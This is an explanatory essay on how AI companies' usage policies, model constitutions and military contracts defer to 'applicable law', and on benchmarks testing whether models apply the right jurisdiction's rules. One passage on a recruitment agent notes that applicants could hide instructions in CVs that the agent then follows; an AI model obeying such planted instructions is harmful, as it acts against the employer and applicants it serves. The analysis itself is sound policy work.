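A company's usage policy generally applies wherever the company sells its models. Laws differ between those places, so the policy has to set some rules for everyone and leave others to local law.

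### Rules for customers

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect in its current form on 12 November 2026, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed on 20 November. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has not changed since December 2024. The table gives an example of each kind of safety term.

| Kind of term | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prohibition | Designing weapons | Developing weapons | Content that facilitates terrorism |
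| Fixed condition for sensitive uses | A qualified person reviews personal medical advice before the patient gets it | A human reviews high-stakes actions | A human supervises automated decisions that could harm people's rights |
| Supplement for a region, product or customer | A policy on supported regions | Principles for national security work | A separate policy for health AI models |
| Clause that defers to the law | Customers must not break any "applicable laws or regulations" where they are | The policy is "no substitute for legal requirements" | Customers must not violate "applicable law or regulations" |

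Some of the prohibitions have exceptions for governments. Anthropic may agree on different restrictions with a government customer if it judges that the contract and safeguards adequately address the possible harms. OpenAI can exempt particular partners from some of its rules, and its customers need approval for any national security, law enforcement or intelligence use. An outsider therefore cannot learn from either policy what an army may do with the company's models.

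A fixed rule can be stricter than the law. A gallery in the EU may show an installation that reads visitors' emotions, like the one Autischer and colleagues tested, but the artist could not build it on Anthropic's model, Claude, because Anthropic bans emotion recognition everywhere except for medical or safety reasons. OpenAI bans inferring emotions only in workplaces and education, much like the AI Act. Anthropic also treats everyone under 18 as a child "regardless of jurisdiction", even where the local age of majority is lower.

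The fixed conditions often refer to local law. Anthropic's policy requires a qualified person to review advice on an individual's taxes, and that person must hold a licence if the law requires one for that work. Germany generally reserves paid tax advice for licensed professionals, while US federal law lets people without a professional licence prepare tax returns for a fee. A company with a tax chatbot would need a reviewer in both countries but might need a licensed one only in Germany. OpenAI bans tools that give tailored advice that "requires a license" unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved, so this rule would not apply to tax advice in a country where such advice needs no licence.

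OpenAI's rule on human review also lists "product safety components" among the sensitive areas, but does not specify which definition applies, such as the AI Act's or the Machinery Regulation's.

The supplements mostly determine which policy applies or who may have access. Anthropic's regional policy restricts where customers can use or offer Claude, but a business in a supported country still has to look up that country's law. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) covers one family of health models, so a developer who read only Google's general policy could miss the one that governs their product.

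Clauses that defer to applicable law are hard to avoid because no company could list every relevant law in every country and keep the list current. Anthropic states that its requirements do not replace local law, or the machinery, aviation or medical device rules that apply to physical equipment. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* gives the less generous explanation that AI companies use such terms to shift liability to users. Both explanations can be true, and under either one, a customer that treats the policy as a complete list of its duties is using it as a default checklist.

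Policies also change faster than most laws. Anthropic announced its current version 35 days before it took effect, and OpenAI gave 30 days' notice. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications, but at least one looks larger. An earlier update applied the high-risk requirements only to outputs that reach consumers, not to dealings between businesses. The requirements now apply to anyone who uses Claude for a listed purpose, including ranking job applicants. An employer that set up an internal ranking tool under the old wording may now have to use a qualified reviewer and tell applicants about the AI.

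### Instructions for the models

Companies also publish documents describing how their models should behave. These matter for "applicable law" clauses because a model often has to answer before anyone has checked the law.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) deals most directly with laws that permit harm. It says that people's conscience and professional standards act as a backstop when the law allows something catastrophic, or changes to allow it, and it asks Claude to provide the same backstop. It also says Claude's support for checks on power should not depend on whether the law requires them. But if a legal activity would endanger only the person asking for help, Claude should generally respect that person's choice.

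The constitution gives less guidance when the law is unknown or differs by place. Under the constitution, Claude should follow relevant laws as a conscientious professional would and treat the rule of law as one of many values to weigh, but Claude is largely left to work out which country's law is relevant. Suppose someone asks whether they can buy a certain medicine without a prescription and doesn't mention where they live. A careful professional would ask, or explain that the answer varies, and the constitution supports that response but doesn't require it.

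Anthropic can add more specific guidelines, for example on where to draw the line on medical or legal advice. The legal scholar Yuval Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, finds the section on these guidelines very brief and abstract, and notes that their sources are unclear. An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) also calls it regrettable that the constitution leaves out international human rights standards. Such standards would give a model something to rely on where local law is weak, for instance when a user asks it to track down a journalist's sources, but they are too general to settle whether a pharmacist may sell a particular drug.

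OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Its first draft, from 2024, included a rule to "comply with applicable laws". OpenAI noted that it can be hard to determine which laws apply, for example when the user and the developer are in different jurisdictions, but did not solve this problem.

OpenAI's Model Spec uses levels of authority to settle conflicts between instructions. Neither users nor developers can override its hard rules, which are mostly prohibitions. A model that follows them will refuse to help build a bomb whatever the developer's instructions, without first checking the local law on explosives. Hard rules work well for a few extreme harms but are less useful for a question about employment law, where advice that is legal in one country may be illegal in another.

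OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a revision of 29 October 2026 that reorganised the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't show a model what to do in difficult cases. Conflicts between legal systems often have no obvious answer.

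Both documents describe intentions. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, so a business can't treat either text as a guarantee of what the model will do.

### A health chatbot in Germany and the United States

Suppose a business is building a health chatbot on Claude for customers in Germany and the United States and is considering two versions. The basic version explains conditions and treatments in general terms. The personal version interprets a user's symptoms and suggests treatment.

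For the basic version, Anthropic requires little beyond telling users that they are talking to an AI, because general information is exempt from the high-risk requirements. For the personal version, a qualified person must review each recommendation before the user receives it. If 400 users a day ask for personal advice and each review takes three minutes, the business needs 20 hours of review a day, or about three clinicians. The chatbot could also no longer give personal advice instantly.

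The business might need fewer clinicians if it used an OpenAI model. OpenAI requires "appropriate involvement" by a licensed professional when tailored advice needs a licence. This might mean that the professional approves the design and checks a sample of answers. A separate rule on human review covers medical actions that materially affect someone's safety, but it is debatable whether advice counts as an action.

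| Duty for the personal version | Anthropic's policy | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose that users are talking to an AI | Required | Required by the AI Act unless it is obvious | No general federal duty, but some states require it |
| Have a qualified person review the advice | Required before delivery | Depends on medical licensing and device law | Depends on the state |
| Get the product approved | Left to local law | A notified body must assess software that informs diagnosis or treatment | FDA authorization is likely to be necessary for software that diagnoses patients |
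| Protect health data | No access or sharing without consent | EU data protection law | The main health privacy law, HIPAA, often does not cover independent apps, but other laws may |
| Give the right emergency number | No rule | No specific rule for chatbots | No specific federal rule for chatbots |

"United States" is too broad for some of these rows. Illinois, for example, bans companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. States also license doctors separately, so a doctor licensed in Texas may not be entitled to advise a user in Ohio or Germany. Anthropic requires the reviewer to have whatever licence "applicable law" demands but does not specify whose law that is, so the business has to work this out for each place where it has users.

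The last row is a duty that nobody has clearly assigned. Under the constitution, Claude should refer people to emergency services when a life is at risk, even if the business would prefer otherwise. The emergency number depends on the country (112 in Germany, 911 in the United States), but the usage policy doesn't require the business to give the model the user's location.

Drug names raise a similar problem. An American visiting Berlin who is already taking acetaminophen might ask the basic version for general information about paracetamol. These are two names for the same drug, and too much of it can cause fatal liver damage. If the personal version is a medical device, its maker has to consider such hazards as part of risk management. The basic version may fall outside device law, and Anthropic does not require anyone to review its answers, so the version that looks safer could have fewer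 safeguards.

The business can close these gaps cheaply by asking for the user's location and having a pharmacist check the standard answers for each country. It also needs to name someone to watch for changes in the law, because the "applicable law" clause makes the business responsible for complying with new rules but provides no notice of them.

### The Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses

In early 2026 Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, disagreed over whether the law should be the only limit on the department's use of Claude. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

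Department of War officials argued that the military must already obey the law, and that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) adds that, in the company's own talks with the department, officials considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the company's reasons in a public statement on 26 February. He argued that current models are not reliable enough to run weapons without human involvement. He also argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. Agencies can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. If he is right, a contract that permits every lawful use would permit much of what Anthropic wanted to prevent.

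The talks failed. Anthropic said this was because it could not get the two prohibitions into its contract, according to *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (The Intercept, 2026). President Trump ordered the government to phase out Anthropic's tools within six months. According to the University of Oxford comment, the department designated the company a supply-chain risk on 4 March, a label normally meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit.

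OpenAI had reached its own agreement with the department on 27 February. It opposed the designation of Anthropic and asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company. OpenAI wanted to support the military and to calm the conflict between the government and the industry. It claimed that it shared both of Anthropic's limits and had added a third, on high-stakes automated decisions, but it accepted a contract for "all lawful purposes".

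OpenAI said that it does not rely on the contract's wording alone. The department can reach the models only through the cloud, where OpenAI runs its own safety filters, and OpenAI staff with security clearances are involved in the work. The company argued that fully autonomous weapons would need a model installed on the weapon itself. That is plausible for a drone that must keep working when its connection is jammed, but less convincing for a weapon that stays online or for command-centre software that selects targets for many weapons at once.

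### Which laws the contract fixes

OpenAI addressed the worry that the government could change the law or its own policies. It said the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so the department would still have to meet the current standards if they were relaxed later. OpenAI thus described the references as static, but the terms it published only partly support this.

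| Published term | What defines the limit | Type of reference |
|---|---|---|
| Use for all lawful purposes | "Applicable law" | Dynamic on an ordinary reading |
| No independent direction of autonomous weapons where human control is required | Law, regulation or department policy, with no date | Probably dynamic |
| Testing of autonomous systems | Directive 3000.09, dated 25 January 2023 | Static |
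| Handling of private information | The Fourth Amendment, two named statutes, an executive order and department directives, with no version dates | Unclear |
| No intentional domestic surveillance | Mainly the contract's own words | Mostly fixed |

The contract gives a version date only for the directive on autonomous weapons. It also names the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, but the year is part of the act's name. Congress has amended it many times, and nobody would expect an intelligence officer to follow the 1978 wording. A president can amend the executive order without Congress.

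Citing a dated edition of Directive 3000.09 may also protect less than it seems to. The contract cites that edition for the duty to test autonomous systems, but the limit on directing weapons is in the previous sentence and depends on whether "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The 2023 directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human *judgment* over the use of force. The department could argue that judgment is a weaker standard than control, in which case the directive might rarely trigger the limit.

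Suppose that in 2028 the department adopts a new policy that lets a group of drones attack without human control, and no other law forbids it. If the contract's reference to department policy is dynamic, the new policy immediately removes the contractual limit, so the department has changed its own obligations without asking OpenAI. If the reference is static, any human control that the 2026 policies required still applies, and the department needs OpenAI's agreement to use the model for such attacks.

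Now suppose Congress instead tightens the law and requires a warrant before agencies can buy location data. A static reference would leave the older, weaker rule in the contract, but this would hardly matter because the department has to obey the new statute regardless. A static reference therefore gives a supplier that wants to preserve limits a minimum that later laws can add to.

If a better testing method replaced the one in the 2023 directive, the department might have to satisfy both, which would be a milder version of the problem with the 1960s crane standards. But a dynamic reference is much riskier when the party it restrains controls the referenced text, and the department writes its own directives, whereas employers could not rewrite the crane standards.

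A contract can avoid the problem by stating the limit itself. After criticism of the first version, OpenAI and the department added language on 2 March that bans intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. The ban explicitly covers deliberate tracking with personal data bought from companies, the practice that worried Amodei. Because such purchases can be legal, the ban goes further than a promise to obey the law. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement.

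The new language still begins with "consistent with applicable laws", which the department could cite to argue that the ban covers only surveillance that is already illegal. The explicit reference to purchased data weakens that argument. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave a larger gap, because an agency monitoring foreigners could collect a great deal about Americans without targeting them.

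The Intercept criticised OpenAI for releasing only snippets of the contract and asking the public to trust it about the rest. The complaint is justified here, because a single unpublished clause could make every reference static, as OpenAI described them, or let the department update them all. OpenAI's explanation is good evidence of what the company believes it agreed to, but weaker evidence of how the department would read the contract in a dispute.

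### Who should set the limits

The department has a serious argument about democratic control, because voters can remove a government but not the head of an AI company. An army also cannot easily plan around a supplier that may change its policy at a month's notice. If every supplier added its own limits, officers might need to check which company's model they were using before each operation.

Anthropic's argument depends on what the law covers. Legislatures act slowly, and much military and intelligence work is secret, so courts may not see a harmful practice for years. A company may also decline to sell a product for a use it considers dangerous, as suppliers do in other industries. The case for a written exception is especially strong when the government says it has no plans for that use, because it then gives up little by agreeing. In the long term, Congress is better placed to set such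 limits, because its rules would apply to every supplier and the department could not rewrite them.

OpenAI has since moved some way towards the view that lawfulness is not enough. In its Principles for National Security Partnerships, which its usage policy now incorporates, OpenAI accepts that AI can create risks that existing legal frameworks "may not fully anticipate", and that some frameworks may have to change before deployment is appropriate. It also refuses to support domestic uses such as inferring sensitive traits about identifiable people to disadvantage them, and this refusal does not depend on local law.

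The principles require people to make informed decisions about a weapon's conditions of use, such as the type of target, the area and the duration, but they do not require a person to approve every action. This is more permissive than a phrase like "human control" might suggest. OpenAI may support systems that help with targeting, though it promises to examine them more closely.

OpenAI expects its decisions on particular projects to build up "case law" that clarifies the principles. It plans to share these precedents within the company, as far as legal and security obligations allow, but has promised outsiders only that it will communicate changes to the principles themselves. Only OpenAI's staff will therefore be able to read the precedents that show what "appropriate human judgment" means in practice.

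## Whether AI systems find the rules that apply to them

A usage policy that requires customers to obey "applicable law" leaves them to find out which laws apply. Some will ask an AI system. Others will use an *AI agent*, which plans and carries out a task in several steps with tools such as email or a database. An agent may act in several countries before anyone looks up their rules.

To use the right rules, an AI system has to establish the facts that determine the duties (product, role, place and date), get the text that sets those duties, follow any reference to another text, and apply the rules correctly. Researchers have tested some of these steps much more than others.

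### An agent's actions decide which laws apply

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) maps the EU laws that an agent's provider may have to follow. The provider's duties depend on what the agent does to the outside world, in which field, and whose rights it affects. How an agent is built reveals little about these duties, because most agents have much the same design, a language model connected to tools. Under the AI Act, an agent that screens CVs is high-risk, while the provider of an agent with the same design that summarises meeting notes has only transparency duties.

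Their trigger table links eight other EU laws to concrete actions. This is a shortened version:

| Law | Action that triggers it | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Looks up a customer's order and logs the conversation | Have a lawful basis and use no more data than necessary |
| Data Act | Reads a smart meter to give advice on energy use | Give the user access to the data |
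| Digital Services Act | Flags a post on a platform and shows it to fewer people | Give the author reasons |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Writes code as a program that customers install | Design it securely and report vulnerabilities |
| Product Liability Directive | Tells a client to sell investments because of stale data | Compensate for harm from a defective product |
| Medical Devices Regulation | Suggests diagnoses from patient notes | Have the product assessed as a device |
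| NIS2 Directive | Repairs control systems at an energy company | Report incidents within 24 hours |
| Data Governance Act | Runs a marketplace for users' data | Notify the authorities and stay neutral |

The liability example is doubtful. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a purely financial loss like this client's.

To use the table, a provider asks whether each of the agent's tools processes personal data, connects to a product that generates data (such as a thermostat), publishes or moderates content on a platform, or operates in a regulated sector. The answers show which laws to check. An agent that can connect to new tools after its release may therefore trigger a law that nobody checked. Testing every possible path in advance is unrealistic, because an agent that chooses among ten tools at each of five steps has up to 100,000 paths.

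Nannini and colleagues divide this work into twelve steps, numbered 0 to 11. In steps 0 to 2, the provider works out whether it has one AI system or several, who is responsible for the underlying general-purpose model, and whether the system is high-risk. Steps 3 to 7 cover the AI Act's requirements on quality management, risk management, data, logging and human oversight, and cybersecurity. In steps 8 and 9, the provider checks the Cyber Resilience Act and then other laws. It then has the system assessed (step 10) and monitors it after release (step 11).

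The paper puts its steps in a slightly odd order. It calls the inventory of an agent's actions the provider's foundational task but leaves it until step 9. A provider that learned only then that the GDPR limits what it may log would have to return to step 6 and redesign its logs. Making the inventory first would avoid this.

The sequence dates from April 2026 and still uses the August 2026 deadline that the Omnibus postponed. It also covers only EU law, but an agent on the internet can easily act outside the EU.

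### One recruitment agent in three cities

Suppose an employer uses an agent to fill jobs in Berlin, Denver and New York City. The agent reads the CVs, emails a rejection to the weakest 60% of applicants, chats with the others and ranks them for a recruiter. The table lists some of the employer's duties on 1 January 2027.

| | Berlin | Denver | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rules on the agent | GDPR and the AI Act's transparency rules | Colorado's new law | Local Law 144 |
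| Notice | How the employer uses applicants' data, and that the chat is with an AI | A prominent public notice | A notice to candidates who live in the city, ten business days in advance |
| Bias testing | No set test | No set test | An independent audit within the past year, with a published summary |
| Automatic rejection | Generally not allowed, with narrow exceptions | Allowed, with a letter within 30 days and human review if commercially reasonable | Allowed |
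| Records | Delete when no longer needed, usually within months | Keep proof of compliance for three years | Generally keep for one year under federal hiring rules |

Different rules apply to the same rejection email in each city. In Berlin, the GDPR generally bans fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone, so a recruiter would probably have to consider each rejection properly. The main safeguard comes before the email in New York City and after it in Denver.

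The EU trigger table would not list every duty, even for an employer in Berlin. If the employer has a works council, German law requires the council's consent to guidelines for selecting staff, including those an AI system helped to draw up.

Which rules apply depends on the date as well as the place. A day earlier, Colorado's 2024 Act would still have formally applied. The Berlin column will become much longer on 2 December 2027, when the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment begin.

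### Which country models assume

People often ask about the law without mentioning where they live. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, wrote 60 short prompts on subjects such as unemployment insurance without naming a country. They gave the prompts in English and Chinese to seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-Chat, under three sets of instructions. A bilingual annotator identified which country each of the 2,520 answers applied to.

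| Instructions and models | English answers that used US rules | Chinese answers that used China's rules |
|---|---|---|
| None, four US models | 29.2% | 42.9% |
| None, three Chinese models | 16.1% | 61.7% |
| "Give only one answer", all seven | 74.5% | 53.3% |

Most of the other answers compared several countries or stayed general. All seven models showed the same pattern, so the language of the question mattered wherever the developer was based. A Chinese speaker in Berlin who asks about unemployment insurance in Chinese is much more likely to read about China's rules than Germany's. Telling models to answer "directly and concisely" made little difference, but insisting on a single answer made them far more likely to choose one country.

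The prompts were bare phrases, and real questions usually contain more clues. The researchers also recommend that models ask where the user lives, but the labels do not show how often models did so.

In *WildSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on real questions in English about sensitive subjects such as health, money and law. When the question gave no sign of a place, about 9% of answers assumed US laws, institutions or norms. With web search on, the overall figure rose to 13%, although the Gemini model improved.

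These rates are probably lower than in Wang and Suresh's experiment because many of the questions, such as those about religion or diet, hardly depend on the country. The rate for legal questions alone could be higher. The result for web search is more worrying, because a model that assumes the wrong country will search for the wrong law.

### Whether answers change with the place

In *CrossLex*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can apply the law of China, California and Germany to the same facts. In one case, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. In China the contract may depend on a guardian's approval. In California the minor may be able to cancel it, and in Germany it may need a parent's consent, before or after the purchase.

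The benchmark has 6,149 questions on 55 legal issues. Some questions name one place. In others, the model must choose the correct combination of answers for all three places, or match each place to an answer from a list. Models must also cite the relevant laws, and a model scores 100 for citations only if it cites every law on the benchmark's list and no others.

| | GPT-5.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
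|---|---|---|---|
| Correct for one named place | 99.6% | 98.3% | 100% |
| Chose the correct combination | 98.1% | 98.7% | 99.1% |
| Matched all three places correctly | 43.7% | 86.9% | 40.5% |
| Citation score, one place | 60.0 | 60.6 | 46.1 |
| Citation score, matching | 18.7 | 51.5 | 24.4 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models know the rules but have trouble connecting them to the right legal system. The matching scores for GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro may exaggerate this problem. A model that confused California with Germany would still get China right, but these two models scored only 42% to 51% on each place separately, barely more than on all three together. So when they failed, they usually got every place wrong, which could mean that they struggled with the task's format as well as the law. The researchers had also kept only questions on which three other models agreed, including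 the earlier GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Claude's mistakes look more like real confusion between places.

The model often failed to cite the right laws, even when the question named the place and the model answered correctly. Citing a real but irrelevant law also lowers the citation score, so a low score does not necessarily mean that the model invented a law. The design of *Place Matters* (2025) tests for invented laws more directly. Models answer the same legal query for Los Angeles, London and Sydney, and must give a law, the exact provision and a summary of it, which a reader can compare with the real text.

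### Judging compliance and following a policy

Models do better when someone gives them the right text. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), Marino, Hunter and colleagues created 120 extracts from the technical documentation of imaginary high-risk systems. Three legal experts rated how likely each system was to comply with one article of the AI Act, on a scale from 1 to 5. Ten models then rated the same extracts after being given the text of the article. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the experts' median rating for 113 of the 120 extracts. The worst, o3 mini, was more lenient than the experts in 54% of cases.

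The models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The experts also disagreed. They gave ratings of 1, 5 and 5 for one credit scoring system, so no model could have matched them all. Harmonised standards, once available, should make some of these judgments easier, but the models would then need the standards as well as the article.

The newer *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) tests five specialised assistants and three general systems on 110 open-ended questions about the AI Act. GPT-5.5 answered 89.1% completely correctly with web search, and 89.4% when it received five relevant excerpts instead. The specialised assistants ranged from 63% to 90%. Only two of them beat all the general systems on the overall score, which also rewards short and fast answers.

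GPT-5.5 cited nearly all the articles that the experts expected, but also roughly one unnecessary article for each expected one. A company that treated every cited article as binding would do a lot of needless work.

Models can easily miss a reference to another law. For example, Article 10(5) of the AI Act lets providers use sensitive personal data to check for bias under certain conditions, on top of the rules in data protection law. A correct answer to one question had to mention those rules, but the judging model marked them as missing in 36 of 48 checks across all eight systems.

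Virgolin and colleagues set 1 May 2026 as the cutoff date for the law, but the contest ran until mid-August, after the Omnibus had taken effect. One question asks whether an industrial robot needs a separate assessment under the AI Act, and the expected answer relies on Article 43(3). That article stopped applying to such robots in July, when machinery moved to Section B. An assistant that found the current law in August could therefore have lost points for a correct answer.

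Other benchmarks test whether an agent follows a written policy during a task. In tau²-bench, the successor to tau-bench, the agent handles requests from a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telecoms company. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that the agent must either refuse a forbidden request or carry out an allowed one correctly. *PolicyGuard* (2026) uses the benchmark with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its main measure is how often an agent succeeds in four attempts out of four. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt would pass this strict test only 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of the time. The strictness makes sense because a company needs its agent to follow the policy with every customer.

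*Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that in tau-bench the supplied policy is right by definition. The agent never has to work out whether a different policy applies, or whether the law overrides the one it has.

Checking an agent's compliance is also difficult. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared several automatic methods for grading agents on tau²-bench. The methods' agreement with human labels on policy compliance ranged from 0.595 to 0.672, while calling every run compliant would have scored 0.688. The best AI judge fell to 0.460 when it received the policy. The human annotators agreed only 65% to 74% of the time, so some of the difficulty lies in the policies and in what counts as compliance.

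### A test for references between texts

When one legal text refers to another, an AI system can miss the reference and answer from the first text alone, retrieve the wrong text or an outdated version, or misapply the right one. The experiments mostly measure misapplication.

| Experiment | Missed reference | Wrong text | Misapplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Suresh; Ceron and colleagues | No, but they test whether a model assumes a country | No | No |
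| Yang and colleagues | No | Partly, through citations | Yes |
| Marino and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
| Virgolin and colleagues | In a few questions | Partly, within one law | Yes |
| tau²-bench | No | No | Yes |

None of them systematically tests references between legal texts. Two other projects come closer. *CRAwLeR* (2026) tests search tools with questions that depend on a link between two provisions. Each question must describe the substance of the linked provision without citing its number, so matching keywords is not enough. This tests retrieval well, but whoever wrote the question had already noticed the link.

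In *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025), models translated rules on consumer complaints into formal logic. One rule allowed a company to close a complaint if the customer agreed or if the company had complied with certain other clauses. The models wrote a suitable condition for complying with those clauses but didn't connect it to their translations of the clauses, so the condition could never be met. Better instructions did not solve the problem. Current models may do better, but this shows that a system can copy a reference accurately and still fail to follow it.

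A direct test could use pairs of almost identical rules. Suppose a folder contains two editions of an invented standard. The 2024 edition requires a company to keep test records for three years, and the 2026 edition requires five. One rule refers to "standard X, 2024 edition" and the other to "standard X, as amended". The correct answer is three years for the first rule and five for the second. A second pair could use the same rules with the periods in the two editions swapped, so the correct answers become five and three years.

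| What the AI system does | Pair 1, static | Pair 1, dynamic | Pair 2, static | Pair 2, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows each reference | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Answers "five years" from memory | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Always uses the newest edition | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Always uses the oldest edition | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

All three bad habits would score 50% if researchers scored each answer separately, but zero if they required all four answers to be right. Researchers should also record which files the system opens. A system that opens neither edition has missed the reference, and one that opens the wrong edition has retrieved the wrong text. If it opens the right edition but still gives the wrong period, it has misapplied the text. Including a few rules that are complete on their own would show whether the system also looks for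 references that do not exist.

### Operating in several places

The simplest method is to ask the user. Wang and Suresh recommend that a system ask for the location when it matters, or state at the start which place its answer covers. Asking adds only one message, but the name of a city may not be enough. In the recruitment example, New York City's notice requirement depends on where the candidate lives, while other duties depend on where the job is. Users may not know which of these facts matter, so the system has to ask for them specifically.

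A system can also look up the current law, but the results on web search suggest that it has to know the place first. Yang and colleagues found that giving models retrieved laws improved their scores only a little. Following citations can help. *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (2026) describes a tool that searches the 725 articles of Japan's Civil Code, then adds any article cited in the search results. This usually expands the list from 10 articles to between 11 and 17, and can find relevant articles that share no wording with the question. But a search tool cannot follow a reference to a standard that it has no licence to read.

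Some companies may prefer to apply the strictest rule everywhere, which works when the rules differ only in degree. If one country requires ten days' notice and another requires five, giving ten days' notice satisfies both. Like a merged checklist, this approach fails when duties conflict, as they do for the recruitment agent's records. Keeping everything for the three years Colorado requires would break the rules in Berlin, and deleting it within months would break Colorado's. Colorado's rule protects applicants' ability to prove what happened and Berlin's protects their privacy, so neither is stricter. The employer has to keep separate records for each city.

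Rules can also differ in kind, as with the 16-year-old's membership. Requiring a parent's consent everywhere might satisfy German law, but in California the minor could probably still cancel. The shop needs a consent form for Germany and a cancellation procedure for California. Incident reports raise a similar problem, as they do for frontier developers. Nannini and colleagues describe a healthcare agent that exposes patient data through a compromised connection. Its provider may have to warn a cybersecurity team within 24 hours and notify a data protection authority within 72 hours, and the first report does not replace the second.

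Another option is to limit what the agent does in each place. The employer could switch off automatic rejections in Berlin and keep them in Denver. For general-purpose agent platforms, Nannini and colleagues suggest excluding sensitive uses, such as employment or credit, through technical controls as well as contract terms. They warn that a general disclaimer against high-risk use will not be enough if customers can easily use the product that way. These limits are reliable when the company can verify the place or the use, but they can deprive people of a useful service just because the company has not studied their local law.

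The last method is to refer the case to a person. Nannini and colleagues report a rule of thumb from Spain's data protection authority that an agent should not combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data, and independent actions that affect people without human oversight. The recruitment agent combines all three. Its untrusted input includes CVs, where an applicant could hide instructions that the agent then follows. A recruiter should therefore approve its rejections, whatever the city. But a person without the right text is not much better off than a model, and the experts in Marino and colleagues' study disagreed with each other even when they had the text.

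These methods work best together. The agent should ask for missing facts, look up the dated text and show it to the user. If it cannot open a referenced text, or if two duties conflict, it should stop and refer the case to a person. Applying the strictest rule is a reasonable shortcut for deadlines and amounts, but only if someone has checked that the rules don't differ in other ways.

### Machine-readable standards

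Better data could make some of this easier. *Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every AI system come with a machine-readable file listing its results on bias, its energy use and the origin of its data in a standard format. The paper compares this file to a software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that became common after the US government began to require it from suppliers. A company could then measure its system once and use the results in several countries.

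Wasi and colleagues acknowledge that shared metrics would not harmonise legal thresholds. Suppose the recruitment agent's file shows that it selects women at 0.75 times the rate of men. The employer would still need to know the local law to decide what to do with that number. In New York City, the employer would also need an independent auditor's figure. In Denver, the number might serve as evidence in a discrimination case. In Berlin, it might prompt the employer to change the system.

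A file in the proposed format may not contain the fact that a rule requires. The format would let developers choose among fairness measures, including the ratio of selection rates and *equalized odds*, which compares error rates between groups. A file that reported only equalized odds would be valid but would lack the ratio that New York City requires. The paper also acknowledges that large companies could shape such a standard to suit themselves.

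Machine-readable law would help more directly with finding the right text. *Bundesrecht* (2026) provides German statutes in this form, along with a tool that finds the exact sentence or item a citation refers to. If the tool cannot find the exact item, it returns the closest provision and labels the match as partial. This is a good model for AI systems because the label lets a program stop instead of treating a nearby provision as the right one.

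Legislators and standards bodies could publish a similar index of references between laws and technical standards. Each entry would need to list the referenced text, its edition, the date from which it applies, and whether the reference is static or dynamic. The index could be free even if the standards are not, because it would not have to reproduce them.

Turning the duties themselves into code is harder. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* suggests converting each clause of a policy into a check on recorded events and separating the parts open to interpretation. Software could easily check whether the Denver employer sent its letter within 30 days, but it could not settle whether human review was "commercially reasonable".
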